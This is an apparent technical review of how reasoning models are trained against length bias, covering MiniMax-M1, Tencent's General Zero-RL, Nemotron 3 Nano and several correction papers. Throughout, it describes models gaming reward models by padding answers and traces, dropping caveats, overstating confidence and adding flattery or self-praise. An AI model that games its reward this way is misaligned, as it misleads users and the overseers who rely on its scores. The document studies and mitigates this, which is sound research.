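Training on responses cut off after the second correct solution reduced response length by 45% on MATH500 with little change in accuracy. On the science questions in GPQA, the average length fell from 3,228 tokens to 2,086, and accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.1%. On AIME 2024, the average length fell from 9,481 tokens to 5,155, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. That difference is too small to tell whether harder problems need the longer traces. The paper does not test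 chat, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would also think less before answering a chat prompt.

Another option is to add short examples, such as the simple sums in R1's first fine-tuning set. The trace for 5 + 4 is three sentences long in the sample that the developers used as a guide. Their description of the later set of 800,000 examples does not mention such sums. The sums may have influenced the finished R1 only through responses that an earlier version wrote. The released R1 still averaged 845 tokens on elementary word problems. The effect of the short examples is unknown without a run that leaves them out.

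Adding more subjects is not enough. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to 232,000 problems that included chemistry and business as well as math. They measured the effect on other tasks with a transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative change on non-reasoning tasks) / (average relative change on math)

The index was −56.6 for the fine-tuned model, which means a 10% improvement in math came with a loss of about 5.7% on non-reasoning tasks. The index was +38.9 for a model trained on these problems with reinforcement learning. A model doesn't learn when to be brief from a broader set of questions unless some of the responses are brief. Alibaba's developers trained Qwen3 on examples with and without a thinking trace, and marked which kind of response the model should give to each prompt.

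## MiniMax-M1: watching for length bias during the run and correcting the reward model

MiniMax-M1 is an open-weight reasoning model that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released in June 2025. Its developers used both rule-based verifiers and a generative reward model in one reinforcement learning run. They found that the generative reward model was biased toward longer responses, and corrections made before training often failed to prevent this bias during the run. They therefore monitored response length during training and recalibrated the reward model when responses grew longer without improving.

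Later research helps explain why tests before training can miss a length bias, and shows that correcting only for length can make a model worse in other ways. MiniMax published no measurements of how well its own method worked.

### Verifiable tasks and 25,000 general ones

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) lists five groups of tasks for reinforcement learning:

| Tasks | Samples | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
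| Math | Nearly 50,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Logic puzzles of 41 kinds | About 53,000 | A checking program for each kind |
| Competitive programming | 30,000 | Tests |
| Software engineering | Several thousand | Tests run in a sandbox |
| General | 25,000 | Generative reward model |

Some general tasks, such as science questions that call for a short explanation, have a correct answer that can take many valid forms. For these, the generative reward model compares the response with the correct answer and grades it on a five-step scale. The other general tasks, such as creative writing, have no correct answer. The developers paired each with a good reference response, and the reward model scores a new response −1 if it is worse than the reference, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better. For instructions with checkable constraints, a rule-based score also counts.

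The share of general prompts is unknown because the developers changed the mixture during training. If they had sampled every task equally often, it would have been about 15%, much smaller than the share the same assumption gives for DeepSeek-R1's mixed phase.

The three-step score affects how a length bias enters training. MiniMax-M1's algorithm, CISPO, uses GRPO's advantages, so with fine-grained scores it would train on even tiny differences between replies. With the three-step score, four replies to a chat prompt that differ only in length might all earn 0, and the group would have no effect. But if the longest reply is just long enough to beat the reference, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives that reply an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four replies later become long enough to beat the reference, they all earn 1, and the group no longer favors longer replies. Comparison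 with a fixed reference could thus limit growth, but only after replies have become longer than the reference.

CISPO also makes long reasoning easier to learn. The developers found that words such as "Wait" and "Recheck" were rare in their base model's output, so their probabilities changed sharply after one update. GRPO's clipping then excluded these tokens from further updates on the same batch. CISPO caps their weight but keeps them in the loss. It does this whichever reward is used, so longer traces in MiniMax-M1 are not necessarily due to the reward model's bias.

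### Why tests before training can miss a length bias

The developers tried three remedies for length bias before reinforcement learning. They trained the reward model on responses that varied widely in length, source and quality, added adversarial examples to expose its weaknesses, and refined its architecture. These often failed to prevent the bias once reinforcement learning began. This casts some doubt on the effectiveness of R1's length-matched preference pairs, which were also a precaution taken before reinforcement learning.

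Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Developers test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but in training it scores whatever the model being trained currently writes. If the test responses are between 100 and 300 words long, the test cannot show how the reward model scores replies of 800 words. The trained model may start to write such replies because the first small increases in length earned slightly more reward.

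Training can also amplify a bias that is too small to matter in a test. Many RLHF methods penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, the ideal result of training is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two replies are equally good and equally probable at first, and the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher. If good and bad responses in the test set differ by several points, a bias of 0.2 rarely changes which one wins, and accuracy barely suffers. With β = 0.1, however, training makes the longer reply e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the shorter one. CISPO has no such penalty, so it lacks this restraint on the shift.

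The starting model also matters. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. Their proof uses a simplified reward model that adds up three traits, which can be read as length, confidence and quality. Only quality should be rewarded. The correction removes length from the sum, and it appears to work on the test set because the three traits are uncorrelated there.

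In the starting model's own responses, the traits may be correlated. If each trait has a variance of 1 and the correlation between length and quality is ρ, the correction changes the quality of the trained model's responses by

Δquality = −ρ / β

With β = 1, quality rises by 0.5 if ρ is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.5, longer responses from this model tended to be better, so the reward for length had been raising quality as a side effect. The reward model and its test results are the same in both cases, so developers need to look at responses from a model trained with the corrected reward to tell them apart.

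### Monitoring, recalibration and a gradual mixture

MiniMax-M1's developers used metrics to monitor the run for responses that got longer and earned more reward without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. Whenever they detected this, they immediately recalibrated the reward model. They do not explain how. They may have retrained it on recent responses, changed its instructions or adjusted its scores.

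The developers also used reward shaping, value clipping and normalization, which they say make the reward less sensitive to extreme values caused by superficial traits such as length. These techniques are poorly suited to correcting a mild but consistent bias. Scores of −1, 0 and 1 have no extreme values to clip, and normalization preserves the ranking, so the longest response still scores highest if it did before. Reward shaping could include an explicit term for length, but the developers do not describe one for general tasks.

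The recipe includes a length penalty from *DAPO*. In its original form, that penalty applies only near the maximum response length, which was 40,000 tokens in MiniMax-M1's first run. If the developers kept that form, a 500-token chat reply could have grown many times longer without triggering it.

The run began with only verifiable tasks, and the developers gradually mixed in general ones. They said this was to add general abilities without losing skill in math and code. The order also meant less training with the biased reward, much like R1's late preference phase. It could also help with monitoring, because the first part of the run shows how fast math and code responses grow without the generative reward model. A sudden change in that rate after general tasks are added would be a sign that length bias is carrying over to math and code.

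*MiniMax-M1* gives no thresholds for its metrics, no mixing ratios and no ablation (a comparison with a run that omits one of the remedies). It also does not report how often the developers had to recalibrate, or how long chat replies were before and after. The paper is therefore good evidence that the developers encountered length bias and thought it serious enough to intervene, but not that the intervention worked.

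The MiniMax-M1 developers are more specific about other causes of length. Some prompts led to endless repetition, so they stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. Later, they raised the response limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000 in steps, based partly on whether the longest 1% of responses were approaching the current limit. During this extension, wrong responses grew longer much faster than right ones, and the ends of responses degraded into garbled text. The developers traced this to the combination of GRPO's normalization and token-level loss. By then, they had also shifted the data toward harder math and coding problems. Developers who monitored only average length could end up recalibrating the reward model when the loss or the task mixture was the cause.

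### Fitting the bias and removing it

Outside MiniMax, researchers have tested more fully described ways to correct a reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, start from the observation that reward need not rise with length at a constant rate. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network that sees only a response's length and learns to produce numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. This network captures the shape of the length bias. In the last stage, the reward model learns to minimize

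|ρ(r, r̂)| + L_BT

where r is its own score, r̂ is the small network's prediction and ρ is the correlation between them. L_BT is the usual loss for predicting preferences. The first term removes whatever the small network can predict from length, and the second keeps the reward model from forgetting which responses people prefer. The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time, so that the small one can follow changes in the bias.

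The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. They then used the models to pick the best of eight responses, or to relabel 8,000 existing pairs for DPO.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response | Average tokens, best of eight | Average tokens, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
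| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 | 254 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 | 174 |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 179 | 267 |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 123 | 189 |

Bias fitting made the reward models more accurate on short preferred responses and less accurate on long ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8% with Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.3% with Gemma. Responses became 16% to 31% shorter, and length-controlled win rates rose by 2.1 to 4.3 points.

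The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly, so a fixed penalty per token would penalize long responses too much. But most of the responses were under 300 tokens, so the curve is weak evidence about reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens.

The experiment also doesn't test the situation in which MiniMax's offline remedies failed. Zhao and colleagues left out PPO because of the compute it requires. In best-of-eight selection, every response comes from the unchanged starting model, and in the DPO test, the reward model labels only existing responses. Neither method lets a model search, over successive training steps, for new kinds of long response that the corrected reward model still overrates.

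The researchers acknowledge that zero correlation between length and reward may also be the wrong target, because people sometimes want detail. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues make the same objection to earlier corrections, which they say made reward models less accurate by ignoring cases where length legitimately matters.

### Rewriting responses to separate length from content

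Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead of the loss. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by leaving out details. A classifier filtered out rewrites that did not preserve or change the meaning as intended.

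The first kind of rewrite tests for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. If it prefers B once A is cut to B's length without losing any content, the original choice probably depended on length. The researchers counted a pair as length-biased if the reward model's choice reversed in more than half of these comparisons. Of 49,861 pairs, 47.43% were length-biased by this measure. The sample contained only pairs in which the longer response had won, so the share across ordinary preference data is probably lower.

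The researchers then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter reward model on about 412,000 pairs. These included the reversed comparisons, with B marked as better, and pairs of equally long responses in which one was better. They tested the corrected model on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. The original reward model picked the shorter response in 24.9% of these cases, and the corrected one did so in 49.3%.

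The corrected model no longer picked the longer response in most pairs, but it was no more accurate than chance. Its accuracy on the first version of RewardBench, which also uses pairs, was 50.6%, compared with 48.6% before the correction. Both reward models were therefore poor at assessing content, and some of the reversals in the first test may be noise.

Unlike bias fitting, this method has been tested in reinforcement learning. The researchers ran PPO with each reward model, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and compared the resulting models' responses with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

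| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO, original reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO, corrected reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The lengths are probably in characters. PPO with the original reward model did not lengthen responses, although that model strongly favored length. PPO with the corrected reward model made responses 46% shorter than before PPO. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the policy learning to say the same things more concisely, but the correction could also have created some preference for brevity. The plain win rate rose by only 4.1 points, so most of the 18.2-point gain in the length-controlled win rate depends on the adjustment for length.

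### When a length correction causes another problem

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can redirect training toward another, which they call reward bias substitution. They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on chat prompts. A Skywork reward model scored the responses, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

R = R_model − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

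They did four training runs at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

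The researchers' explanation is that expressions of doubt take up space, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A model penalized for length can therefore drop its caveats and lose little reward. But this does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Brevity may have directly caused some of it, if the model had used the extra tokens to recall facts before it answered. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about recalibrating the reward model, because it penalized length in the reward and left the reward model unchanged.

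In a second test, Lamparth and colleagues applied two published corrections to five reward models and had each model select the best of several responses. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the correlation became negative for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. Training on these scores with GRPO would therefore tend to favor short replies, even though the overall correlation is close to zero. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

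The other correction was nulling, from an earlier paper by Fein and colleagues. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they were testing their own method. Nulling improved results for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Five showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own retests. Another 12 showed that the trained model improved, but did not measure whether other unwanted traits had increased. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained model's quality. The main results for bias fitting and rewritten pairs cover length, win rates and accuracy, but they also leave out other unwanted traits such as overconfidence and flattery.

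Flattery is worth measuring because it can also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Responses that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A reward that favors brevity could therefore also favor agreement, though flattery did not rise significantly in the GRPO experiment.

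### What a monitoring rule would need to record

None of these studies recalibrates a reward model in the middle of a run, so MiniMax's method remains untested outside the company. To make such a test possible, developers would need to record the following at regular intervals, on a fixed set of prompts:

- the lengths of traces and final answers, separately for chat, math and code, with the longest responses as well as the average
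- the share of responses that hit the token limit or fall into repetition
- accuracy on math and code, and the quality of chat replies according to people or a judge that plays no part in training
- the reward at a given length, and the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt
- stated confidence, factual accuracy and agreement with the user
- the task mixture, the loss settings and the version of the reward model.

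The independent judge matters most for chat, because the verifier already provides an independent measure for math and code. If developers measure success in chat with the same reward model that favors length, longer replies will seem better and the developers won't notice the bias.

The rule also needs a threshold. Suppose the developers compare the current model with an earlier version on *n* chat prompts and the judge picks the current model's reply in a share W of them. A simple rule would raise an alarm if average length has grown by more than a set percentage and

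W < 0.5 + 2 · √(0.25 / n)

The second term is twice the standard error, which measures how much W varies by chance. With 500 prompts, growth in length triggers an alarm unless the current model wins at least 54.5% of comparisons. With 100 prompts, it would have to win 60%, and the rule would often flag real improvement as padding. The judge should also compare replies of similar length, or its own length bias could hide the problem. For math and code, the developers could set the percentage for length using the verifiable-only part of the run, but for chat they would need repeated runs to learn how much length normally varies.

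An alarm shows that length has grown without a clear gain, but not why. To find the cause, the developers could save the model at that point and continue training in three short branches: one with the current reward model, one with the recalibrated version and one without general prompts. If math traces stop growing only in the branch without general prompts, the general prompts are lengthening them even under the recalibrated reward. If they keep growing in all three, the cause is more likely to be the verifiable tasks or the loss. The branches would also show whether recalibration makes the model more confident or less accurate. Comparing them would avoid relying on rewards from before and after recalibration, which may differ even for the same response.

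## Tencent's General Zero-RL: a length penalty on chat prompts only

Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, used a fixed formula to subtract points for length and left the reward model unchanged, whereas MiniMax's developers corrected theirs during the run. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng et al., October 2025) describes the method. The researchers trained the base models Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on verifier scores and reward-model scores in the same run. As with R1-Zero, "zero" means that no fine-tuning comes before the reinforcement learning.

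The length penalty applies only to chat prompts. It slowed the growth of chat answers, but it also gave the model an incentive to write longer thinking traces before answering. Chat responses grew much faster when training left out the math and science prompts, though responses in the mixed run may have grown more slowly only because that run included less chat training.

### Prompts and scores

| Prompts | Number | Share | Reward |
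|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 178,535 | 52% | 1 or −1 from a verifier |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering and math) | 125,798 | 37% | 1 or −1 from a verifier |
| Chat | 36,125 | 11% | −5 to 5 from a generative reward model, plus the length penalty |

The chat prompts come from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Chat scores cover a range five times as wide as the verifier's. The wider range affects how much the length penalty counts relative to the chat score, but under GRPO it would not give chat more influence over math.

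The researchers left out code because running submitted programs would have made the system more complex. Their results therefore don't cover programming, the skill that declined in DeepSeek-R1's example of reward hacking.

### Penalizing the gap between answer and trace

In a run without the penalty, chat answers grew quickly while the traces before them hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the reward model favored longer answers and that the model was not learning to reason about chat prompts. Their penalty therefore compares the two parts of the response. If *g* is the length of the answer minus the length of the trace, the first term is

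P_gap = 0, if g ≤ L − C

P_gap = (L − C − g) / C, if L − C < g ≤ L

P_gap = −1, if g > L

This is the overlong penalty from *DAPO* with the gap in place of the total length. The penalty reaches its maximum at a gap of L tokens, and C is the width of the range over which it builds up. A second term, P_answer, depends only on the length of the answer. The researchers add both to the reward model's score with a weight of 2:

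R_chat = R_model + 2 · (P_gap + P_answer)

Suppose the model writes a 3,000-token answer after a 500-token trace. The 2,500-token gap contributes the full −1, and the answer's own length contributes −0.75. Multiplying their sum by the weight of 2 gives a penalty of −3.5, about a third of the reward model's range.

The model can reduce this penalty by shortening the answer, which reduces both terms, or by lengthening the trace, which reduces only the first. The table compares three replies to the landlord prompt, with hypothetical reward model scores.

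| Reply | Reward model's score | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000-token answer, 500-token trace | 4 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| The same answer, trace long enough to close the gap | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer short enough to avoid both penalties | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the first two replies would tie for the highest reward. With it, the reply with a long answer and a long trace gets the highest reward, so training makes that combination more likely. The short answer would get it instead if the reward model gave that answer a 3. The penalty therefore shortens answers only when the reward model's preference for the longer one is weak enough. Otherwise, it moves some of the growth into the trace, which users may not see but still have to wait for.

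The cap at −1 also weakens the penalty when answers are already much longer than their traces. If all the replies to a prompt have gaps larger than L, they all lose the same amount, so the gap term doesn't affect their ranking or reward a small reduction in the gap. Only the second term then favors shorter answers.

Other developers have built length control into the reward differently. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese company StepFun trained a model with both verifiable and non-verifiable rewards. A generative reward model compares each chat response with a fixed reference, and a length penalty lowers the confidence score on which the win rate is based. StepFun reports that this suppresses excessive growth in response length. The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* adjusts the reward instead of subtracting a fixed penalty.

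### Training with and without the penalty

Zeng and colleagues tested the penalty by training the 8B model with and without it. With the penalty, traces and answers on chat prompts grew gradually, and the answers stayed shorter than in the run without it. In the 14B run, which also used the penalty, the traces kept growing while the answers leveled off.

In the run without the penalty, long reasoning on verifiable problems was evidently not enough to lengthen the traces on chat prompts. The run included math and science prompts, whose rewards encourage long reasoning, yet the chat traces hardly changed. They grew when the penalty made longer traces earn higher rewards.

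However, chat training without a length penalty can lengthen traces, as it did when Bhaskar and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Their base model, reward model and prompts all differed from Tencent's, and any of these differences could explain why traces grew in their run but not in Tencent's.

A developer who wants longer traces could also include them in the reward model's input. Bhaskar and colleagues tried this with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and the average score across seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suggest that the reward model was poorly suited to scoring reasoning. Tencent's gap term avoids that problem by measuring only the trace's length, but it therefore can't distinguish a useful plan from filler.

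Zeng and colleagues compare lengths with and without the penalty but report no benchmark scores for the run without it, so it is unclear whether the longer traces improved the answers or whether the extra text in the unpenalized answers was useless. Their length curves count characters, while the penalty counts tokens. Mathematical notation usually needs more tokens per character than ordinary prose, so the curves for math and chat are not directly comparable.

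One published response from the penalized 8B model shows that the penalty did not remove all padding. The user asked only for an email requesting approval to replace a departing colleague. The response also includes an introduction calling the draft "polished and professional," an explanation of why the email works and an offer to revise it.

Bhaskar and colleagues counted similar additions in their own models. During reinforcement learning, the share of responses that ended with an offer of further help or a similar invitation rose by 23 percentage points with thinking and 18 without. The share that praised themselves rose by 22 points with thinking and 11 without. But the average number of bullet points rose more without thinking, by 6.8 compared with 3.1. The two models added the same number of words but different content. A penalty on length alone does not determine which sentences a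 model drops.

### Chat prompts alone and mixed with reasoning

The researchers also trained the 8B base model on chat prompts alone, with the penalty still in place. After about 50 steps, the traces and answers began to lengthen sharply, whereas both grew gradually in mixed training. They stopped the chat-only run near step 150 because of this sharp growth and clear signs of reward hacking.

| | Mixed prompts | Chat prompts only |
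|---|---|---|
| With penalty | Traces and answers grow gradually | Traces and answers rise sharply after about 50 steps |
| Without penalty | Answers grow quickly, traces hardly change | Not reported |

The penalty alone did not control length. It may have contributed to the sharp rise in trace length, since a longer trace offsets part of the penalty on a longer answer. A chat-only run without the penalty would show whether traces still lengthened sharply.

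The simplest explanation for the difference between mixed and chat-only training is the amount of chat training. If the mixed run drew prompts in proportion to the size of each set and used the same batch size, about 10.6% of each batch was chat. After 450 steps, it would have processed as many chat prompts as the chat-only run did in 48 steps:

450 × 36,125 / 340,458 ≈ 48

Length in the chat-only run did not start growing rapidly until about step 50. The mixed run would need about 1,400 steps to process as many chat prompts as the chat-only run had by step 150. So the math and science prompts may have delayed the growth without preventing it.

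The researchers could test this by plotting chat response length against the number of chat prompts processed instead of the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues compared their runs this way when they studied logic problems. If the mixed run still had shorter chat responses at the same number of chat prompts, the other prompts would be the likely cause, though the mixed model would also have gone through many more updates by then.

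Another explanation is that reasoning habits carried over from math and science to chat. The researchers show how both models responded when asked to explain a "perspective hierarchy" with chief executives at the top and individual employees at the bottom. They describe the chat-only model's trace as lacking meaningful reasoning. The mixed model's trace defines the term, compares how people at different levels see an organization, and plans the explanation step by step. If training with the verifier teaches the model to use its trace productively, it may have less need to fill the trace with text that only reduces the penalty. But this is one pair of examples, and the penalty could also have caused the longer traces.

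If the smaller amount of chat training slowed the growth, a developer could get the same effect by running fewer chat steps, as DeepSeek did with R1. If reasoning habits slowed it, the developer would have to keep the verifiable prompts in the batch.

### The context window and the loss

The context window, which limits how much text the model can process at once, also grew during training. This could have lengthened responses even if neither reward had favored length. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on a 104-billion-parameter model from Ant Group, trained on math without a learned preference reward. With room for 32,000 tokens, responses were nearly twice as long as with 16,000, but the reward was only slightly higher.

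A larger window cannot easily explain why responses lengthened so early in chat-only training. It is a more plausible cause of the slow growth later in the mixed run. If the window grew on the same schedule with and without the penalty, it can't explain the difference between those runs either.

Tang and colleagues also found that the loss had a large effect on response length. Responses kept growing when every token had equal weight, but stayed about the same length when each response's loss was divided by its length. Liu and colleagues found that the same division encourages long wrong answers, but it also favors short correct ones, so both results can hold. A length penalty that works with one loss may therefore be too weak with another.

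Their experiments also show length growth spreading from some math problems to others. The model's responses kept getting longer even on easy questions that it already answered correctly on the first attempt. If all 16 sampled responses to such a question were correct and properly formatted, their advantages were zero, so any growth must have come from updates on other problems. In a mixed run, some of those updates would come from chat prompts.

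### Accuracy with and without chat prompts

To see what the chat prompts contributed, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on verifiable prompts alone and on the full mixture, for 450 steps each.

| Benchmark | Verifiable prompts only | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 67.4% | 67.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 48.9% | 48.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 71.5% | 84.8% |

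Adding chat prompts did not noticeably harm reasoning. Scores differed by five problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and by about two questions on GPQA-Diamond. The score on Arena-Hard, which measures chat quality, rose by 13.3 percentage points. Longer answers may account for part of that gain, since the researchers mention length control only for AlpacaEval.

The advantage of chat training probably does not come from length alone. On AlpacaEval with length control, General Zero-RL's finished 14B model won 65.0% of comparisons. The math-only model from Huan and colleagues, which also started from Qwen3-14B-Base, won 41.1%, and another 14B model trained only on verifiable tasks won 50.6%. These models differ in ways other than their use of chat prompts, so the gap does not measure the effect of those prompts.

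The comparison doesn't show whether training on chat prompts lengthens responses to math prompts. Zeng and colleagues report how responses to reasoning prompts grew in the mixed run, but not in the run without chat prompts, and the two runs could differ in length despite their similar accuracy. The gap term rewards longer traces on chat prompts, and this could also lengthen traces on math, where no penalty applies.

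## Nemotron 3 Nano: the trace grows though only the answer is judged

Tencent's length penalty favored longer thinking traces before chat answers. Traces also grew in Nemotron 3 Nano, a reasoning model NVIDIA released in December 2025, though its training had no such penalty. During training with a generative reward model that scored only the final answers, responses quickly got longer, and most of the extra length was in the traces. The developers added reward terms that compare the lengths of responses to the same prompt, and report a 30% drop in verbosity. They published no comparison showing how much of the drop came from these terms, or whether math reasoning changed in length.

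### Preference training between two rounds of RLVR

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes four stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, RLHF and a second round of RLVR. Unlike in DeepSeek-R1, where preference rewards came at the very end, the final RLVR stage could still change any effect RLHF had on length.

Each RLVR stage trained on all its tasks at once. The tasks included about 121,000 math problems, 22,000 coding problems and 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly on science, with smaller sets for following instructions, reading long documents and using tools. The developers found that training on only one kind of task often did lasting damage to performance on others. This shows the effects of training spread between tasks, although the finding concerns accuracy, not length. Responses could be up to about 49,000 tokens, and the developers used overlong filtering, so they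 did not penalize responses that ran past the limit. They describe no length penalty for these stages.

For RLHF, the developers trained a generative reward model from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than Nano. It takes two answers to the same request, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Nano wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so the developers compared each response only with the next one, and the last with the first, which took 16. A response's base reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons.

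If both answers in a match receive the same score, the ranking breaks the tie:

s₁ ← s₁ + (3.5 − ranking)

s₂ ← s₂ + (ranking − 3.5)

If both score 4 and the ranking is 3, a slight preference for the first answer, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5.

### How an unread trace gets longer

As in DeepSeek-R1, the answer's advantage also applies to every token of the trace, so traces grow if longer ones tend to lead to answers that score even slightly higher.

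Suppose the model writes four replies to the landlord prompt, with traces of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the reward model scores their answers 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. GRPO's normalization magnifies these small differences, so training strongly favors the longest trace.

NVIDIA's developers argue that this growth differs from reward hacking, because most of it was in text that the reward model did not judge. They compare it to DeepSeek's finding that a model can use more computation on thinking to get higher rewards. The argument rules out one kind of hacking, since text the reward model doesn't read can't directly raise the score. But a model can still use its trace to work out what kind of answer will score well. When Bhaskar and colleagues rewarded the word "absolutely," their thinking model adopted it much sooner than the non-thinking one. If NVIDIA's reward model gave higher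 scores for a confident tone or a particular layout, longer planning could have helped Nano produce it, and the reward would have risen without any benefit to the user.

The developers also write that the prompts in preference data usually don't require extensive reasoning, and they call the extra thinking redundant. If it was redundant, it didn't improve the answers, so training must have reinforced it because of a bias in the reward model or an effect of the loss, which can favor long responses under any reward. The answers themselves also grew, and an ordinary length bias could have contributed to that.

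A direct test would have people compare answers the model wrote after short and long traces on the same prompts. If people preferred the answers written after long traces, the extra thinking was useful. If only the reward model preferred them, the growth would count as reward hacking in the usual sense, even though the reward model never saw the trace.

Other developers have also combined answer-only scoring with restraints on length. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a later NVIDIA model on five sets of tasks, one at a time. They gave their model judges only the final answer or the final state of the task. In three of the five runs, they added small reward terms to discourage overlong responses, cut-off turns or excessive persistence.

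### Comparing lengths within a group

NVIDIA's developers call their method group relative length control. It measures the trace and the answer separately. If ℓᵢ is the length of the trace in response *i*, its weight is

wᵢ = 1 − (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

The shortest trace in the group has a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0. The developers subtract the group's average weight from each one, do the same for the answers, and add both results to the base reward:

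Rᵢ = R_base,ᵢ + 0.5 · (wᵢ − mean(w))_trace + 0.5 · (wᵢ − mean(w))_answer

The table applies the trace term to the four landlord replies. The answers are equally long, so the answer term is zero.

| Trace tokens | Weight | Adjustment | Reward model's score | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | +0.22 | 3.9 | 4.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | +0.09 | 4.0 | 4.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 4.1 | 4.07 |
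| 5,000 | 0.00 | −0.28 | 4.2 | 3.92 |

The adjustment reverses the order. The longest trace now beats the shortest only if its answer scores more than half a point higher, before any bonus. Half a point is an eighth of the range of helpfulness scores. It is also the gap that a slight preference in one tied match creates between two responses, once each response's two matches are averaged. The length term can therefore cancel the reward model's narrow preferences, but a reply that scores a full point higher still wins.

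The adjustments for the shortest and longest traces always differ by half a point, however much the lengths differ. Traces of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,040 tokens would receive the same four adjustments as those in the table. The developers chose relative lengths so that the method would not penalize prompts that need long responses. But the method also favors shorter traces even when every trace in the group is already short.

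One very long trace can shrink the differences between the other traces' adjustments. If the last trace had 21,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the adjustments would be +0.14, +0.12, +0.09 and −0.36. The adjustments for the 1,000-token and 3,000-token traces would then differ by only 0.05 points, instead of 0.25.

Subtracting the average weight keeps the group's average reward unchanged, which is the developers' stated reason for doing it. The subtraction doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward anyway.

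Unlike Tencent's penalty, this method does not reward the model for lengthening a trace to match a long answer, but it does let a short trace offset a long answer, and vice versa. A response with the shortest trace and the longest answer gets the same total weight as one with the longest trace and the shortest answer. Because the method scales each part to its own range, cutting 50 tokens from the answer can count as much as cutting 4,000 from the trace. That could suit users, who read only the answer, but cutting the answer saves less computation.

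### A bonus for the shortest good response

The response with the shortest trace gets another 0.5 points if its base reward is at or above the 80th percentile of the group, roughly the top three or four of 16. The response with the shortest answer can earn a bonus on the same terms. In the landlord example, the response with the shortest trace has the lowest score, so it gets no bonus for its trace.

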